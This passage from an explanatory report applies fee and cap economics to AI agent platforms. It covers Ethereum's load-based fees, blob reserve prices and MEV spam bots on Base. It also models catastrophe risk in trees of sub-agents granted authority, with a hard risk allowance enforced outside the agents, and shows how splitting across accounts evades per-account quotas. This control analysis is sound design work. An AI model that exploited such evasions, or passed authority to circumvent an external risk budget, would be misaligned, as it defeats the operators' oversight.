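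If each agent with authority creates m sub-agents on average, and each sub-agent receives authority with probability s, the reproduction number of authority is R = m × s. Agents with authority can therefore each create three sub-agents without authority growing indefinitely, as long as fewer than one in three sub-agents receives it on average.

Every agent with authority causes a catastrophe with a small probability p, independently of the others. Wang calculated the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree and found three regimes.

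| R | Chance of a catastrophe when p is small | With p = 0.5% | With p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about p/(1 − R) | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | proportional to the square root of p | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | close to the chance that the tree grows forever | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is below 1, the tree has 1/(1 − R) members on average and each adds about p to the risk, so reducing p reduces the tree's risk proportionally. When R is above 1, the tree may grow forever, and if it does, it will eventually produce a catastrophe however small p is. Making each agent 500 times safer then lowers the risk by less than one percentage point.

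Wang also derives prices per unit of risk and computing for a planner who wants the most useful work from fixed budgets of both. An agent should take an option only if its value, including what its sub-agents are expected to achieve, covers both charges. Suppose the price of risk is 5 per percentage point, and a second and third sub-agent with authority would each add one point of risk. If the second would add 8 of value after the computing charge and the third would add 4, the agent should have two sub-agents with authority. If the planner cuts the risk budget, the price of risk rises or stays the same, and the least valuable grants of authority are dropped first.

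These prices depend on preset budgets and estimates of each action's risk, not on how busy the machines are. The derivation also assumes that authority dies out on average under every policy the planner may choose, so it shows how to allocate risk in a tree that is already under control.

The risk charge is due when a sub-agent receives authority, because a sandboxed sub-agent that its parent later discards has not exposed anyone to the catastrophe. Charging at creation would use up the risk budget on exploration. Wang simulated both rules with a risk budget of 5 per cent and a charge of 1 per cent. In each episode, the parent compared several candidates and gave authority only to the one that looked best. Charging at creation limited the parent to five candidates. When the charge applied only to the candidate that received authority, the best number to compare was fourteen, and the average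 result, net of computing costs, was 5.75 per cent better. The candidates were random numbers, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real agents.

A sandboxed sub-agent still uses processor time from the moment it starts. Wang notes that a sandboxed tree with a reproduction number above 1 can use unlimited computing, and calls for separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once. So the advice to create sub-agents freely applies only to the risk of catastrophe.

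Wang's main safety guarantee comes from a hard cap. The first agent has a fixed risk allowance, and a control program outside the agents deducts the estimated risk of each grant of authority before it takes effect. Once the allowance is gone, no agent in the tree receives more authority. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk stays within the allowance. This is true for any R and even if failures tend to happen together.

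The guarantee depends on accurate risk estimates. Suppose half of all candidates are harmless and half carry a 2 per cent risk, so a charge of 1 per cent is correct on average. If a parent tends to pass authority to the difficult or suspicious-looking cases, the true risk of each grant may be close to 2 per cent. Wang does not show how to produce estimates that remain valid under this kind of selection.

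### Fee or cap

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives economists a standard way to compare a charge with a limit. In its model, a regulator must set either a price or a quantity without knowing exactly what compliance will cost firms. One example is clean air, which costs firms money to provide and benefits the public. On an agent platform, the corresponding good is restraint. Its cost is the value of the actions agents give up, and its benefit is avoiding the damage those actions would have done.

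Weitzman measures the advantage of a price over a quantity as

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit of restraint rises. B″ is the rate at which its benefit changes, and it is negative because the first units of restraint prevent the worst damage. σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the marginal cost. A price is better than a quantity if Δ is positive, and worse if Δ is negative. The formula can also be written as σ²/(2C″²) × (C″ + B″), so the sign depends only on which slope is steeper. For a platform, a fee is better if the value of an extra call falls faster than its damage rises as load grows, and a cap is better if the damage rises faster.

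For the original customers of the platform above, the value of an extra thousand calls falls by $1 when load increases by 1,000 calls per second, so C″ is 1. Suppose that an extra thousand calls does $1.00 of damage at the target load, and that demand turns out to be 50 cents per thousand calls higher or lower than expected. If the damage per thousand calls rises by only 20 cents over the next 1,000 calls per second, a fixed fee of $1.00 is better than a fixed cap by an average of 10 cents per second. If it rises by $5, the cap is better by an average of 50 cents per second. When demand is high, load under the fixed fee rises to 1,500 calls per second, where an extra thousand calls is worth $1.00 to the agents but does $3.50 of damage.

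In computer systems, damage usually rises steeply near capacity. In a simple queue with random arrivals and service times, the average time to get through is 5 times the average service time when the server is busy 80 per cent of the time, 10 times at 90 per cent, and 100 times at 99 per cent. *Gas Fees on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) says that a network failure caused by exceeding hardware limits seems harder to reverse than a badly set price. Weitzman's example of steep damage is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the authorities only offer a price for each flight, too few planes may turn up and people may die.

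A price also works badly when C″ is close to zero, because many actions then have nearly the same value and a small error in the price leads to far too many or far too few of them. Thousands of agents running the same software with the same default fee cap could easily produce this kind of demand. In an extreme case Roughgarden describes, a rule raises the fee by half after a full block and cuts it by a third after an empty one, and a huge backlog of transactions has fee caps between 1.1 and 1.4 times the current fee. All the caps are above the current fee, so the next block is full. The fee then rises above all the caps, so the following block is empty, and this cycle can repeat forever. With Ethereum's smaller steps, the oscillation would eventually stop, though perhaps only after many blocks.

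If many users have independent costs, a common price leads those who can cut back cheaply to do most of the cutting, whereas fixed individual quotas don't adjust for these differences. This advantage of prices grows with the number of users, but Weitzman showed that it disappears when everyone's costs move together. The costs of agents built on the same model and reacting to the same news may come close to moving together.

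He compared instruments that stay fixed for a while. He pointed out that the choice between them no longer matters if a planner can adjust them continually and everyone responds at once. Ethereum's fee changes every 12 seconds, which is nearly continual for a person, but a cascade with a new generation every second would run for twelve generations at the same fee.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, used this analysis while working on the fee rule. Digitopoly's *Buterin on blockchain transaction fee economics* (2018) summarizes his advice as regulating the price when social costs do not rise rapidly with scale, and limiting the quantity otherwise. Buterin adds in his slides, *Transaction fee economics*, that the best policy is rarely purely one or the other.

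Ndiaye (2024), in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls*, argues that a price suits blockchains with unpredictable demand because it lets the amount of block space adjust. In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty only enlarges the advantage that a price or a limit already has from the slopes of the cost and benefit curves. Ndiaye and Weitzman agree that a limit looks better when costs and demand rise together. This is likely on an agent platform if the event that sends out a wave of agents also busies the people who deal with their output.

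*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combined price and quantity controls by proposing tradable pollution quotas with an upper and a lower bound on their price. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) explains that this does better than a pure price or a pure quantity if the regulator chooses the bounds well. This is because each pure instrument is a special case of the combination, as *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) notes.

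The useful combination for an agent platform is a fee plus a hard cap on load. Suppose calls do $1 of damage per thousand up to a load of 1,500 calls per second, and $10 per thousand beyond that. At a fee of $1 per thousand, demand is 1,000 calls per second on a normal day, 1,500 on a busy day and 2,500 in a surge. With only the fee, all 2,500 calls get through in a surge. The last 1,000 are worth about $1.50 to the agents and do $10 of damage, a net loss of $8.50 every second. A cap of 1,000 calls per second prevents this loss, but on a busy day it also turns away 500 calls per second that are worth more than the damage they do. A fee of $1 per thousand with a cap of 1,500 gives the right load in all three cases.

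Even with the cap, the platform has to choose which 1,500 calls to admit during a surge. If it accepts them in order of arrival, the fastest senders win, and in a cascade those may well be the agents causing the trouble. Tips or a rising fee can give priority to the more valuable calls. An upper bound on the price, as in the proposal by Roberts and Spence, would be dangerous here because the platform would have to admit more calls to keep the price within the bound, and it might do so just when it was close to failing.

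Ethereum has continued to add caps alongside its fee. Until the Fusaka upgrade, a single transaction could fill a block. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) explained that this created a risk of denial-of-service attacks and hindered parallel processing. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed a limit of 16,777,216 units of gas per transaction, which applies however much the sender is willing to pay. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the limit would affect only a few sophisticated users and would have cost each of them at most 0.27 ETH over that period.

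### Splitting one user into many

Under a uniform fee per call, a user can't save money by splitting calls across many accounts, because the smaller bills add up to the same amount. Splitting doesn't keep the fee from rising either, since the operator calculates it from total load. Nor does it get around a hard cap on the whole platform, which limits the total number of calls regardless of who makes them.

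Rules that depend on how much each account does are easy to evade. If every account has a quota of 100 calls, a user with fifty accounts can make 5,000. A surcharge on heavy or fast users, such as the one Tomašev and colleagues suggest for unusually fast agents, has the same weakness. Suppose the first 100 calls from an account cost a tenth of a cent each and each further call costs one cent. A user who makes 5,000 calls pays $49.10 from one account, but $5.00 if the calls are split evenly across fifty.

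The operator can defend such a rule by charging a fee to open an account. In this example, each additional account saves the user 90 cents, so a fee above 90 cents would make splitting pointless. A deposit or an identity check can also deter splitting, but both burden honest newcomers. Wang's risk allowance offers another solution for sub-agents. A parent can pass on part of its allowance but cannot copy it, so its descendants' shares never add up to more than it had, however many sub-agents it creates. A similar rule would work for quotas of calls or computing, although the principal could still open a second account and get a new allowance.

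Ethereum's cap on single transactions keeps each one to a manageable size but does not limit how much one sender can use. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter expect senders to break large transactions into smaller ones. A rich buyer can still fill a block with several transactions.

Users can also spread their load over time, and a uniform fee gives less protection against that. Under Ethereum's formula, a full block followed by an empty one leaves the base fee 1.6 per cent lower than before. An agent fleet on an otherwise quiet system could send a burst at twice the target load in every other interval, and the fee would slowly fall. Buterin suggested an exponential version of the formula in which the fee depends only on total use to date. With that version the fee would not fall, but the bursts would still not raise it.

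To stop one party from taking most of the capacity, an operator has to know which accounts that party controls. A uniform fee and a platform-wide cap work without that knowledge, but they treat one firm making 600 calls per second the same as 600 people making one each.

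## How Ethereum's fee has behaved

Ethereum's load-sensitive fee has run in public since 5 August 2021, so researchers can check the models against it. Over weeks, it has kept average load within a few per cent of the target, but load has often swung between almost nothing and the maximum from one block to the next.

### Why load swings when demand is steady

A fee may never settle if many users are willing to pay nearly the same price. In the earlier example, blocks alternated between full and empty because fee caps were clustered just above the current fee.

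Ethereum's smaller steps would eventually end this cycle for a fixed backlog, but copies of one agent can keep arriving. Suppose copies of a single program want 3,000 calls per second from the platform with a target of 1,000 and a maximum of 2,000. All have the same default cap of $1.00 per thousand calls.

| Interval | Fee per 1,000 calls | Load (calls per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.950 | 2,000 |
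| 2 | $1.069 | 0 |
| 3 | $0.935 | 2,000 |
| 4 | $1.052 | 0 |
| 5 | $0.921 | 2,000 |
| 6 | $1.036 | 0 |

The fee can't settle because no fee produces a load of 1,000. Every copy tries to get in when the fee is $1.00 or less, and none does when it is higher.

In less extreme cases, the fee's behaviour depends on the price elasticity near the target. Suppose the fee is 1 per cent too high. If the elasticity is 8, load is 8 per cent below the target, and Ethereum's rule cuts the fee by an eighth of that, or 1 per cent, which corrects the error. If the elasticity is 16, the rule cuts the fee by 2 per cent, so the fee alternates between 1 per cent too low and 1 per cent too high. Above 16, each correction misses by more than the last, until the limits on block size stop the swings from growing.

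Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, worked out how much users' maximum fees must vary for the fee to settle. In one case, the users who arrive between blocks want twice the target in total, and their maximum fees are spread evenly over a range. With Ethereum's step of one eighth, the formula guarantees that the fee settles if the width of the range is about 14 per cent of its middle value, for example from 93 to 107. Higher demand requires a wider range. By the elasticity arithmetic above, agents that want ten times the target would need caps spread over a range about 60 per cent as wide as the fee. A developer could randomise the default cap, but varying it by a few per cent either way would not be enough for a large fleet.

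In another example from the paper, a block holds 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 users arrive per block, who value a transaction at amounts spaced evenly from 200 to 230. A fee of 225 would bring load to the target. But the block is full at 220 and empty at 230, so blocks keep swinging between full and empty.

Leonardos and colleagues also proved that for any fixed step size, some pattern of demand makes the fee chaotic in a strict mathematical sense, even with no randomness in the rule or in demand. The fee can then follow cycles of every length, and some fee paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. The proof uses a known theorem that a continuous rule is chaotic if it can raise a number twice in a row and then bring it back to or below its starting point on the third step. With users' valuations spread evenly from 200 to 220 and Ethereum's step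 of one eighth, they found chaos when arriving users wanted five times the maximum block size.

If demand is steady, the fee, even when chaotic, eventually stays within 12.5 per cent of the price that would bring load to the target. So users see a fairly stable price while the machines alternate between idleness and full load. In simulations, these swings in load were more common when demand was noisier or higher, and when the system queued transactions whose caps were below the current fee. Agents that hold back calls and resubmit them as soon as the fee drops would create the same kind of backlog.

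A shared resource that recovers slowly has a different stability limit. *Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (Fassman, Kelkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a fee for the network capacity that operators use to pass transactions to each other. In its model, a fixed share of the used-up bandwidth returns in each round, and the target is half of the bandwidth available at the time. A reviewer's attention is more like this bandwidth than like block space, because a backlog from one hour reduces the attention available in the next.

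In theory, the fee returns to its resting point after a small disturbance only if its step stays within a limit. If a quarter of the missing bandwidth returns each round, that limit is 2.8 divided by the elasticity, compared with 2 divided by the elasticity for Ethereum's block space. The elasticity in the main simulation is 8, so the limit is 35 per cent.

| Maximum rise or fall per round | Typical distance of the fee from its resting point |
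|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 35% (the limit) | 12.5% |
| 45% | 23.9% |
| 65% | 37.4% |

The theory assumes honest operators and steady demand. To use the formula, a designer would also need to know the elasticity, which nobody has measured for most systems.

### Average load stays near the target

Swings in load matter less to a system that can absorb short bursts, as long as the average load stays near its target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that Ethereum's rule keeps the long-run average load between the target and about 6.3 per cent above it, even when the fee is chaotic.

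The small excess over the target arises because equal numbers of full and empty blocks would make the fee drift down. If every block is either full or empty, keeping the fee in the same region over a long period takes about 113 full blocks for every 100 empty ones. About 53.1 per cent of blocks are then full, and since a full block is twice the target, the average load is 106.3 per cent of the target. Any mixture with more moderate blocks gives a smaller excess. The exponential version of the rule has no such drift, so it has no excess.

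On Ethereum, measured load averaged about 2.9 per cent above the target until September 2022. The excess dropped to about 2.0 per cent when the network changed how it chooses operators and began producing blocks at regular intervals. Between January and August 2022, the base fee fell from around 100 gwei to around 10, while average load hardly changed.

The result holds for almost any pattern of demand, provided demand is high enough. If users want less than the target even when the fee is zero, load stays below the target and the fee falls towards its minimum. The proof doesn't show whether the target is safe or how long a burst can last before the average comes back down.

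### The first weeks after the upgrade

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared 70,000 blocks from just before the upgrade, starting on 20 July 2021, with 70,000 blocks from the second half of August. To measure how long transactions waited, they ran four computers in North Carolina, Los Angeles, Montreal and Helsinki that recorded when each transaction first appeared on the network. Users could still submit bids in the old format, in which everything above the base fee went to the operator, so the new format spread gradually. The researchers used both this gradual spread and the date of the upgrade to estimate the upgrade's effects, controlling for the time of day and swings in the price of ether.

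Fees did not change much at first. They began to rise about two weeks later, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the new rule was responsible. Bidding did become easier. Most users of the new format set fee caps well above what they ended up paying and left their tips low, which is in theory the best way to bid. The median price in a block was typically 45 gwei for bids in the new format and 54 for bids in the old one. Some of that gap may exist because the early adopters probably included mining pools and professional investors.

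The median wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds in a typical block, and from 34.0 to 18.6 seconds in a slower block at the 75th percentile. In a sample that ran until late October, the median wait was still 41 per cent lower than before. Users with old-format bids also waited less, so part of the gain seems to come from the system as a whole. Two likely causes are that bidding became easier and that blocks could now expand to twice the target when demand was high.

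Before the upgrade, almost every block used about 15 million units of computation, the maximum. Afterwards, use ranged from zero to 30 million, and about a fifth of blocks were full. Liu and colleagues averaged the load over periods of 20 seconds to two minutes and found no significant increase in spikes, especially over periods of 40 seconds or more.

In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) examined individual blocks from 3 to 23 August 2021. In a stretch of 450 blocks with steady demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung between empty and full, much as the 2021 model had predicted. Of all the blocks after the upgrade, 24.4 per cent were more than 95 per cent full.

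They also found that the base fee reacted slowly to a real surge. On the morning of 14 August, in what appears to have been a sale of digital collectibles, the average price in a block went from 41 gwei to 207 and then to 1,360 within two blocks. At 12.5 per cent per block, the base fee would need 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to rise as much. Meanwhile, buyers outbid each other with tips. The operator who produced the most expensive block earned 45.6 ETH, compared with 2.0 two blocks earlier. At the start of this surge, the base fee did very little to limit load or decide whose transactions got in, because the maximum block size did the first and the auction of tips did the second.

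### A step size that changes

A fixed step of one eighth was therefore too large for steady demand and too small for a surge. Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed a variable step, borrowing an idea from internet congestion control. The step grows by 2.5 percentage points if the last eight blocks were on average more than 75 per cent or less than 25 per cent full. Otherwise it shrinks by a twentieth of its current value. It always stays between 1.25 and 100 per cent.

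They simulated this rule and three fixed steps, using demand modelled on the August data.

| Step size | Average fullness (target: 50%) | Blocks more than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 50.5% | 18.6% |
| 12.5% (Ethereum) | 51.0% | 23.2% |
| 25% | 52.0% | 26.4% |
| Variable | 50.1% | 4.7% |

In the simulated collectibles sale, the variable step rose above 45 per cent and then fell again as the fee caught up.

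The variable rule may do less well against a short flood. If a flood begins after a calm period in which the step has shrunk to its minimum, the last eight blocks don't average more than 75 per cent full until the fifth full block. By the tenth, the variable rule has raised the fee by about 85 per cent, whereas Ethereum's rule has more than tripled it. The variable rule's fee overtakes Ethereum's at about the sixteenth full block, roughly three minutes into the flood at Ethereum's present pace. A higher minimum step would narrow the gap but bring back some of the swings in calm periods. The simulated users also didn't change their behaviour in response to the rule, and Reijsbergen and colleagues left open whether operators could manipulate it more easily.

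### How much demand responds to the fee

The price elasticity of demand determines how far the fee has to rise to restrain a surge. Suppose demand suddenly doubles from the target level. If the elasticity is 2, a fee increase of about 41 per cent brings load back to the target. If it is 0.5, the fee has to quadruple, which takes at least 12 blocks. If it is 0.1, the fee has to rise about a thousandfold, which takes at least 59 blocks, or nearly 12 minutes.

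Neither Liu and colleagues nor Reijsbergen and colleagues estimated the elasticity, and comparing fees with load can't reveal it. In 2022, the base fee fell by 90 per cent while average load stayed the same, because demand fell and the rule is designed to keep load steady by adjusting the fee. Calculating the elasticity from those two figures alone would wrongly give zero.

The swings in August 2021 suggest a very high elasticity from one block to the next, since small changes in the fee went along with large changes in load. By the arithmetic above, an elasticity of more than 16 could keep such swings going, although random arrivals also contribute. Many of these users had probably only postponed their transactions. A user who waits 13 seconds for a lower fee moves load from one block to the next, which smooths out peaks but doesn't reduce the total number of actions. Stopping a cascade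 requires agents to drop follow-up actions altogether.

A change in capacity offers a better way to measure the longer-term response. If operators raise the target by 2 per cent and the fee falls by 4 per cent while demand stays the same, the elasticity is about 0.5. Ethereum's operators doubled the block limit from 30 million to 60 million units in several steps during 2025. An estimate from those steps would have to separate their effect from other influences on demand that year, such as movements in the price of ether and the shift of traffic to cheaper blockchains.

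### The blob fee and its reserve price

Since March 2024, Ethereum has charged a second fee that varies with load. A change called EIP-4844 introduced "blobs", 128-kilobyte packages of data that the network keeps for about 18 days. Their main users are Base and similar blockchains, which use them to post records of their own transactions. Blobs have their own target and maximum, initially three and six per block. Their fee could rise by about 12.5 per cent after a full block, and its minimum was one wei (a billionth of a gwei) per unit of data.

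For much of 2024, users wanted fewer blobs than the target, so the fee fell to its minimum of one wei. Because each change is a percentage of the current fee, the fee rises slowly from such a low level. Reaching one gwei takes 176 full blocks, or about 35 minutes.

During that time, the rising fee gives users almost no reason to cut back, because it is tiny compared with the ordinary base fee they also pay on the transaction that carries the blobs. Suppose ether costs $3,000 and the ordinary base fee is 10 gwei. A transaction with six blobs then costs at least 63 cents in ordinary fees. After 100 full blocks, the blob fee has risen about 130,000-fold, but it adds only three hundredths of a cent to the bill.

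EIP-7918, part of the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, added a floor to the blob fee, called a reserve price, that moves with the ordinary base fee. Once the blob fee per unit is below one sixteenth of the ordinary base fee, it stops falling when blocks have few blobs. In the example, the reserve price for six blobs is about $1.47. A 12.5 per cent increase then adds 18 cents to a total of $2.10, which a user might notice. The reserve price is of little use if the ordinary base fee falls to almost nothing, because the reserve price falls with it.

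The same problem could easily arise on an agent platform. If an agent spends two cents on model tokens for each call and the platform charges a thousandth of a cent, doubling the platform's fee raises the cost of a call by only 0.05 per cent. Agents that compare a call's total cost with its value would hardly react. A minimum fee set in proportion to the other costs of a call would make the first increases large enough to affect agents' decisions, but agents would also have to pay it when there is spare capacity.

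### When the fee measures the wrong thing

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and a fixed table lists how many units each operation uses. If the number listed for an operation is too low, an attacker can put a heavy burden on the network's machines while the measured load stays modest.

This happened in September 2016, when Ethereum still sold block space by auction. Ethereum charged only 20 units of gas to look up the size of a program stored on the blockchain, even though the lookup could force a computer to read from its disk. An attacker did this roughly 50,000 times per block, and the network slowed down badly. The lookups used only about a million units of gas per block, so a load-sensitive fee based on gas could have fallen during the attack if the blocks contained little else.

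In October 2016, Ethereum's developers raised the price of the lookup from 20 to 700 units. 50,000 lookups would then have needed 35 million units, far more than a block could hold. The attacker also used another underpriced operation to create about 19 million empty accounts. These accounts took up storage on every full copy of the blockchain until a later upgrade let the network delete them. A fee on current activity does not cover lasting burdens like this unless the price of the action includes them.

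Smaller mismatches are common. Liu and colleagues found that the average block grew by 22 per cent after the 2021 upgrade, from 64 to 78 kilobytes, although the target for computation had not changed. Larger blocks take longer to travel across the network, so two operators are more likely to produce competing blocks. The rate of competing blocks rose by about 3 per cent.

Fassman and colleagues point out that users pay nothing for a transaction that never gets into a block, even though many computers have received it and passed it on. Rejected calls on an agent platform are similar, because the platform still has to receive each one, check who sent it and return an error. If rejections are free, a fleet of agents that retries every second can keep the system busy without paying anything. A fee charged only on admitted calls would not apply to this load, so the platform would also need a small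 charge per attempt or a limit on retries.

### Pricing resources separately

A single fee also works poorly when a system has several bottlenecks. Suppose a platform can handle 1,000 model calls and 1,000 database calls per second at the same time, but fails if either kind exceeds 1,000. If the operator counts both in the same unit and caps the total, the cap has to be 1,000, in case every call goes to the database. Half of the capacity then goes unused when the calls are evenly mixed. With a cap of 2,000, a flood of database calls could bring the platform down before the total reached the cap.

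The single fee has the same flaw. When database calls surge, it rises for everyone and turns away model calls that would have caused no congestion. With separate fees and caps, only the price of database calls goes up, which gives agents a reason to do the job another way if they can, for example by reusing an earlier result.

Ethereum already prices blobs separately, and Leonardos and colleagues mention a proposal by Diamandis and colleagues to extend the base fee to several resources. Each added price also makes more work for users, who have to predict it and set a cap for it. Each new fee can go wrong independently, swinging if its users are too similar or falling to nothing if demand is low, as the blob fee did. It therefore makes sense for an agent platform to start by pricing the one or two resources most likely to fail.

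### What the upgrade can show about limiting activity

Studies of the August 2021 upgrade compare two ways of charging for the same amount of space. Before the upgrade, the maximum block size was 15 million units, blocks were nearly always full, and users bid for places. Afterwards, 15 million units became the target. The change was therefore not meant to reduce activity, and fees should remain stable if demand and capacity stay about the same. The earlier auction also shut out anyone unwilling to pay the going price. Neither system can be compared with a period of free access, so the data can't show how much spam, or how many useful transactions, the new fee prevented.

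The comparison is more informative about bidding and waiting, because the upgrade did change how people bid and how flexible blocks were. The causes are still hard to separate. The maximum block size doubled on the day the new fee began, and flexible blocks might have shortened waits even under the old auction. The gradual adoption of the new bidding format helps isolate the effect of easier bidding, but users chose when to switch.

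The most useful finding for an agent platform is that a simple formula kept average load close to a chosen target for more than a year, despite large changes in demand. But every block also had a hard cap, and most users had a reason to care what they paid. To learn how much activity a fee deters, an operator would have to vary the fee independently of demand, for instance by charging randomly chosen groups of agents different prices, and count both the actions that never happen and those that are only delayed.

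## Trading bots on cheap blockchains

The cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum give better evidence of how much activity a fee deters. Since 2024 their operators have changed capacity and minimum fees, while trading bots have filled much of the space with requests that almost never led to a trade. Most of these bots are simple programs without a language model, but they act without anyone approving each step, and a failed attempt costs so little that some make hundreds for every success.

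### Why the bots probe blindly

People on these networks swap tokens through pools, which are programs that hold two tokens and set the price by formula. A large swap moves the price in one pool but not in the others. For a moment, anyone can buy the token in the cheaper pool and sell it in a more expensive one, in a single transaction. The profit depends on where that transaction lands relative to other people's, and traders call this kind of profit maximal extractable value (MEV).

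On Ethereum itself, a bot can watch pending transactions, calculate the profit in advance and send a single transaction. Most cheap networks keep pending transactions private to protect users from bots that jump ahead of them. A bot there can detect a price gap only when the block is published, and by then a rival has taken the profit. So it continually sends transactions that check prices in many pools as they run, trade if they find a gap, and otherwise stop, so that one might run just after someone's large swap.

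Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes a trading bot on Base. A successful trade earned it 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. For each success, the bot used about 132 million units of gas (computation), including about 350 transactions in which it found nothing to trade. Two swaps made directly can take as little as 200,000 units.

### How much of the capacity they used

Flashbots, which designs auctions for this kind of trading, counted a transaction as spam if it read pool prices at least four times and moved no tokens. By that measure, spam regularly used more than half of all gas on Base, Unichain and OP Mainnet, the main network of the Optimism project. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) instead counted all transactions, including successful trades, sent to programs that had completed at least one profitable round trip between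 pools.

| Early 2025 | Flashbots | Solmaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base: share of gas | 56% | 51% |
| Base: share of fees | 14% | 23% |
| Optimism: share of gas | about 57% | 55% |
| Optimism: share of fees | about 9% | 17% |
| Arbitrum: share of gas | not measured | 7% |

The two studies nearly agree on gas. Their fee figures probably differ because Solmaz and colleagues include successful trades and bots that find an opportunity before sending a transaction, which tend to pay more for a good position in the block. Flashbots' figures for Base also cover only a million blocks in February, while the other study covers the whole first quarter. Flashbots' headline claim that spam bots pay less than a tenth of fees fits Optimism but not Base.

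The ratio of 350 failures to one success is at the high end. Solmaz and colleagues traced transactions on Base to these programs, and 6.3 per cent of those that touched an exchange ended in a trade, or about 15 failures per success. For the ten largest bots, the figure was 0.58 per cent, or about 170 failures per success. On Arbitrum, another cheap network on top of Ethereum, more than half of the attempts ended in a trade, and on Ethereum itself nearly 96 per cent did.

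Flashbots also found that two parties were behind more than 80 per cent of the spam on Base. Bot owners switch between programs, so the market looked fragmented when Flashbots counted by program. The concentration appeared only after Flashbots traced the profits. A quota per account would also have missed the common ownership.

The bots also burdened people outside the market. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the blockchain has to run the failed attempts, and several services that index Base's transactions, including Etherscan, announced they would end free access to their Base data because of the volume.

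### How many attempts a given price lets in

In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) worked out how much spam to expect at a given price. They assume that anyone can run a bot, so bots keep adding transactions until one more would only break even on average.

Suppose a block contains S bot transactions and one price gap, in random order. The gap may open before all of the bots' transactions, between any two of them, or after the last one. That makes S + 1 equally likely places, and only in the last of them does nobody collect. The bots together therefore collect the gap's value r with probability S/(S + 1), and each transaction earns r/(S + 1) on average. Each one reserves s units of computation at a price of g per unit. Entry stops when earnings equal cost:

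r/(S + 1) = s × g, so S = r/(s × g) − 1

Genuine trading creates the gaps, so their total value rises and falls with it. Let D(g) be the amount of computation that genuine users want at price g, D0 the amount they want at a price of zero, and r0 the value of the gaps when use is D0. If the system has room for everyone, the price sits at the floor and

S = r0 × D(g) / (D0 × s × g) − 1

In the paper's example, D0 is 1,200, genuine use falls by 6 units for each one-unit rise in price, s is 20 and r0 is 6,000. At a price floor of 20, genuine use is 1,080 units and the gaps are worth 5,400. A bot transaction costs 400, so bots make 12.5 transactions on average, which use 250 units.

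| Price floor | Genuine use | Spam | Spam's share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,140 | 550 | 33% |
| 20 | 1,080 | 250 | 19% |
| 40 | 960 | 100 | 9% |
| 80 | 720 | 25 | 3% |
| 120 | 480 | 0 | 0% |

Spam responds far more strongly to the price than genuine use does. At a price floor of 20, a one per cent increase cuts spam by 1.2 per cent and genuine use by about 0.1 per cent. But removing the last of the spam drives away much more genuine use for each unit removed. Raising the floor from 20 to 40 removes 150 units of spam and drives away genuine use worth about 3,600 to the users, or 24 per unit of spam. Raising it further to 120 removes the remaining 100 units, but the loss rises to 384 per unit. The operator should stop well short of eliminating spam unless each unit does a great deal of harm.

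Without a floor, a load-sensitive fee in this example would depend on the operator's target load. At a price of 40, total use is 1,060 units, so with a target of 1,060 the fee would settle at 40. With a target of 2,000, the fee would fall to about 6.7, and spam would take up 840 units. The formula counts both probes and purchases as demand.

This is why added capacity helps users less and less. By the paper's formula, if the system in the example has 1,000 units of capacity, genuine users get 68 per cent of the next unit. At 1,330 units, where the price reaches a floor of 20, they get only 29 per cent and the rest goes to spam. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators pick a minimum share, such as 60 per cent, and stop adding capacity when genuine users would get less than that. With a 60 per cent minimum, operators in the example would stop at about 1,070 units. The system would then have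 roughly a tenth less genuine use than at 1,330 units, and well under half as much spam.

Failed attempts have to be charged in full. The formula above charges each transaction for the computation it reserves. If a probe that finds nothing instead used and paid for only half of its reservation, the number of bot transactions would double from 12.5 to 25, assuming one gap per block and a floor of 20. Monad, a newer blockchain, charges for the whole reservation, while Base charges only for what a transaction uses.

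The assumption of free entry looks doubtful when two parties send most of the spam, but this may not matter much. *Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models a contest among a limited number of players who each decide when to act, and Wang and colleagues note that total spam in that model is at most one transaction higher than in their own. A bigger weakness is that Wang and colleagues assume the value of the gaps is fixed, whereas in real markets it can multiply within a week.

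An operator that keeps the fees may also choose the wrong floor. In the example, revenue peaks at a floor of about 96, where genuine use has dropped to 625 units.

### More capacity, more spam

Base raised its capacity in steps after March 2024, when blobs made posting its records on Ethereum much cheaper. Wang and colleagues found that spam grew 184-fold between March 2024 and June 2025, while all other use grew about 11-fold. Flashbots found that almost all of the capacity Base added between November 2024 and February 2025 went to spam. Wang and colleagues, who classify whole programs month by month, estimated that about half of the capacity added up to early 2025 went to spam.

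Over 912 days, a one per cent higher target was correlated with 1.64 per cent more spam. But the operator added capacity during a trading boom, so both figures may have risen for other reasons.

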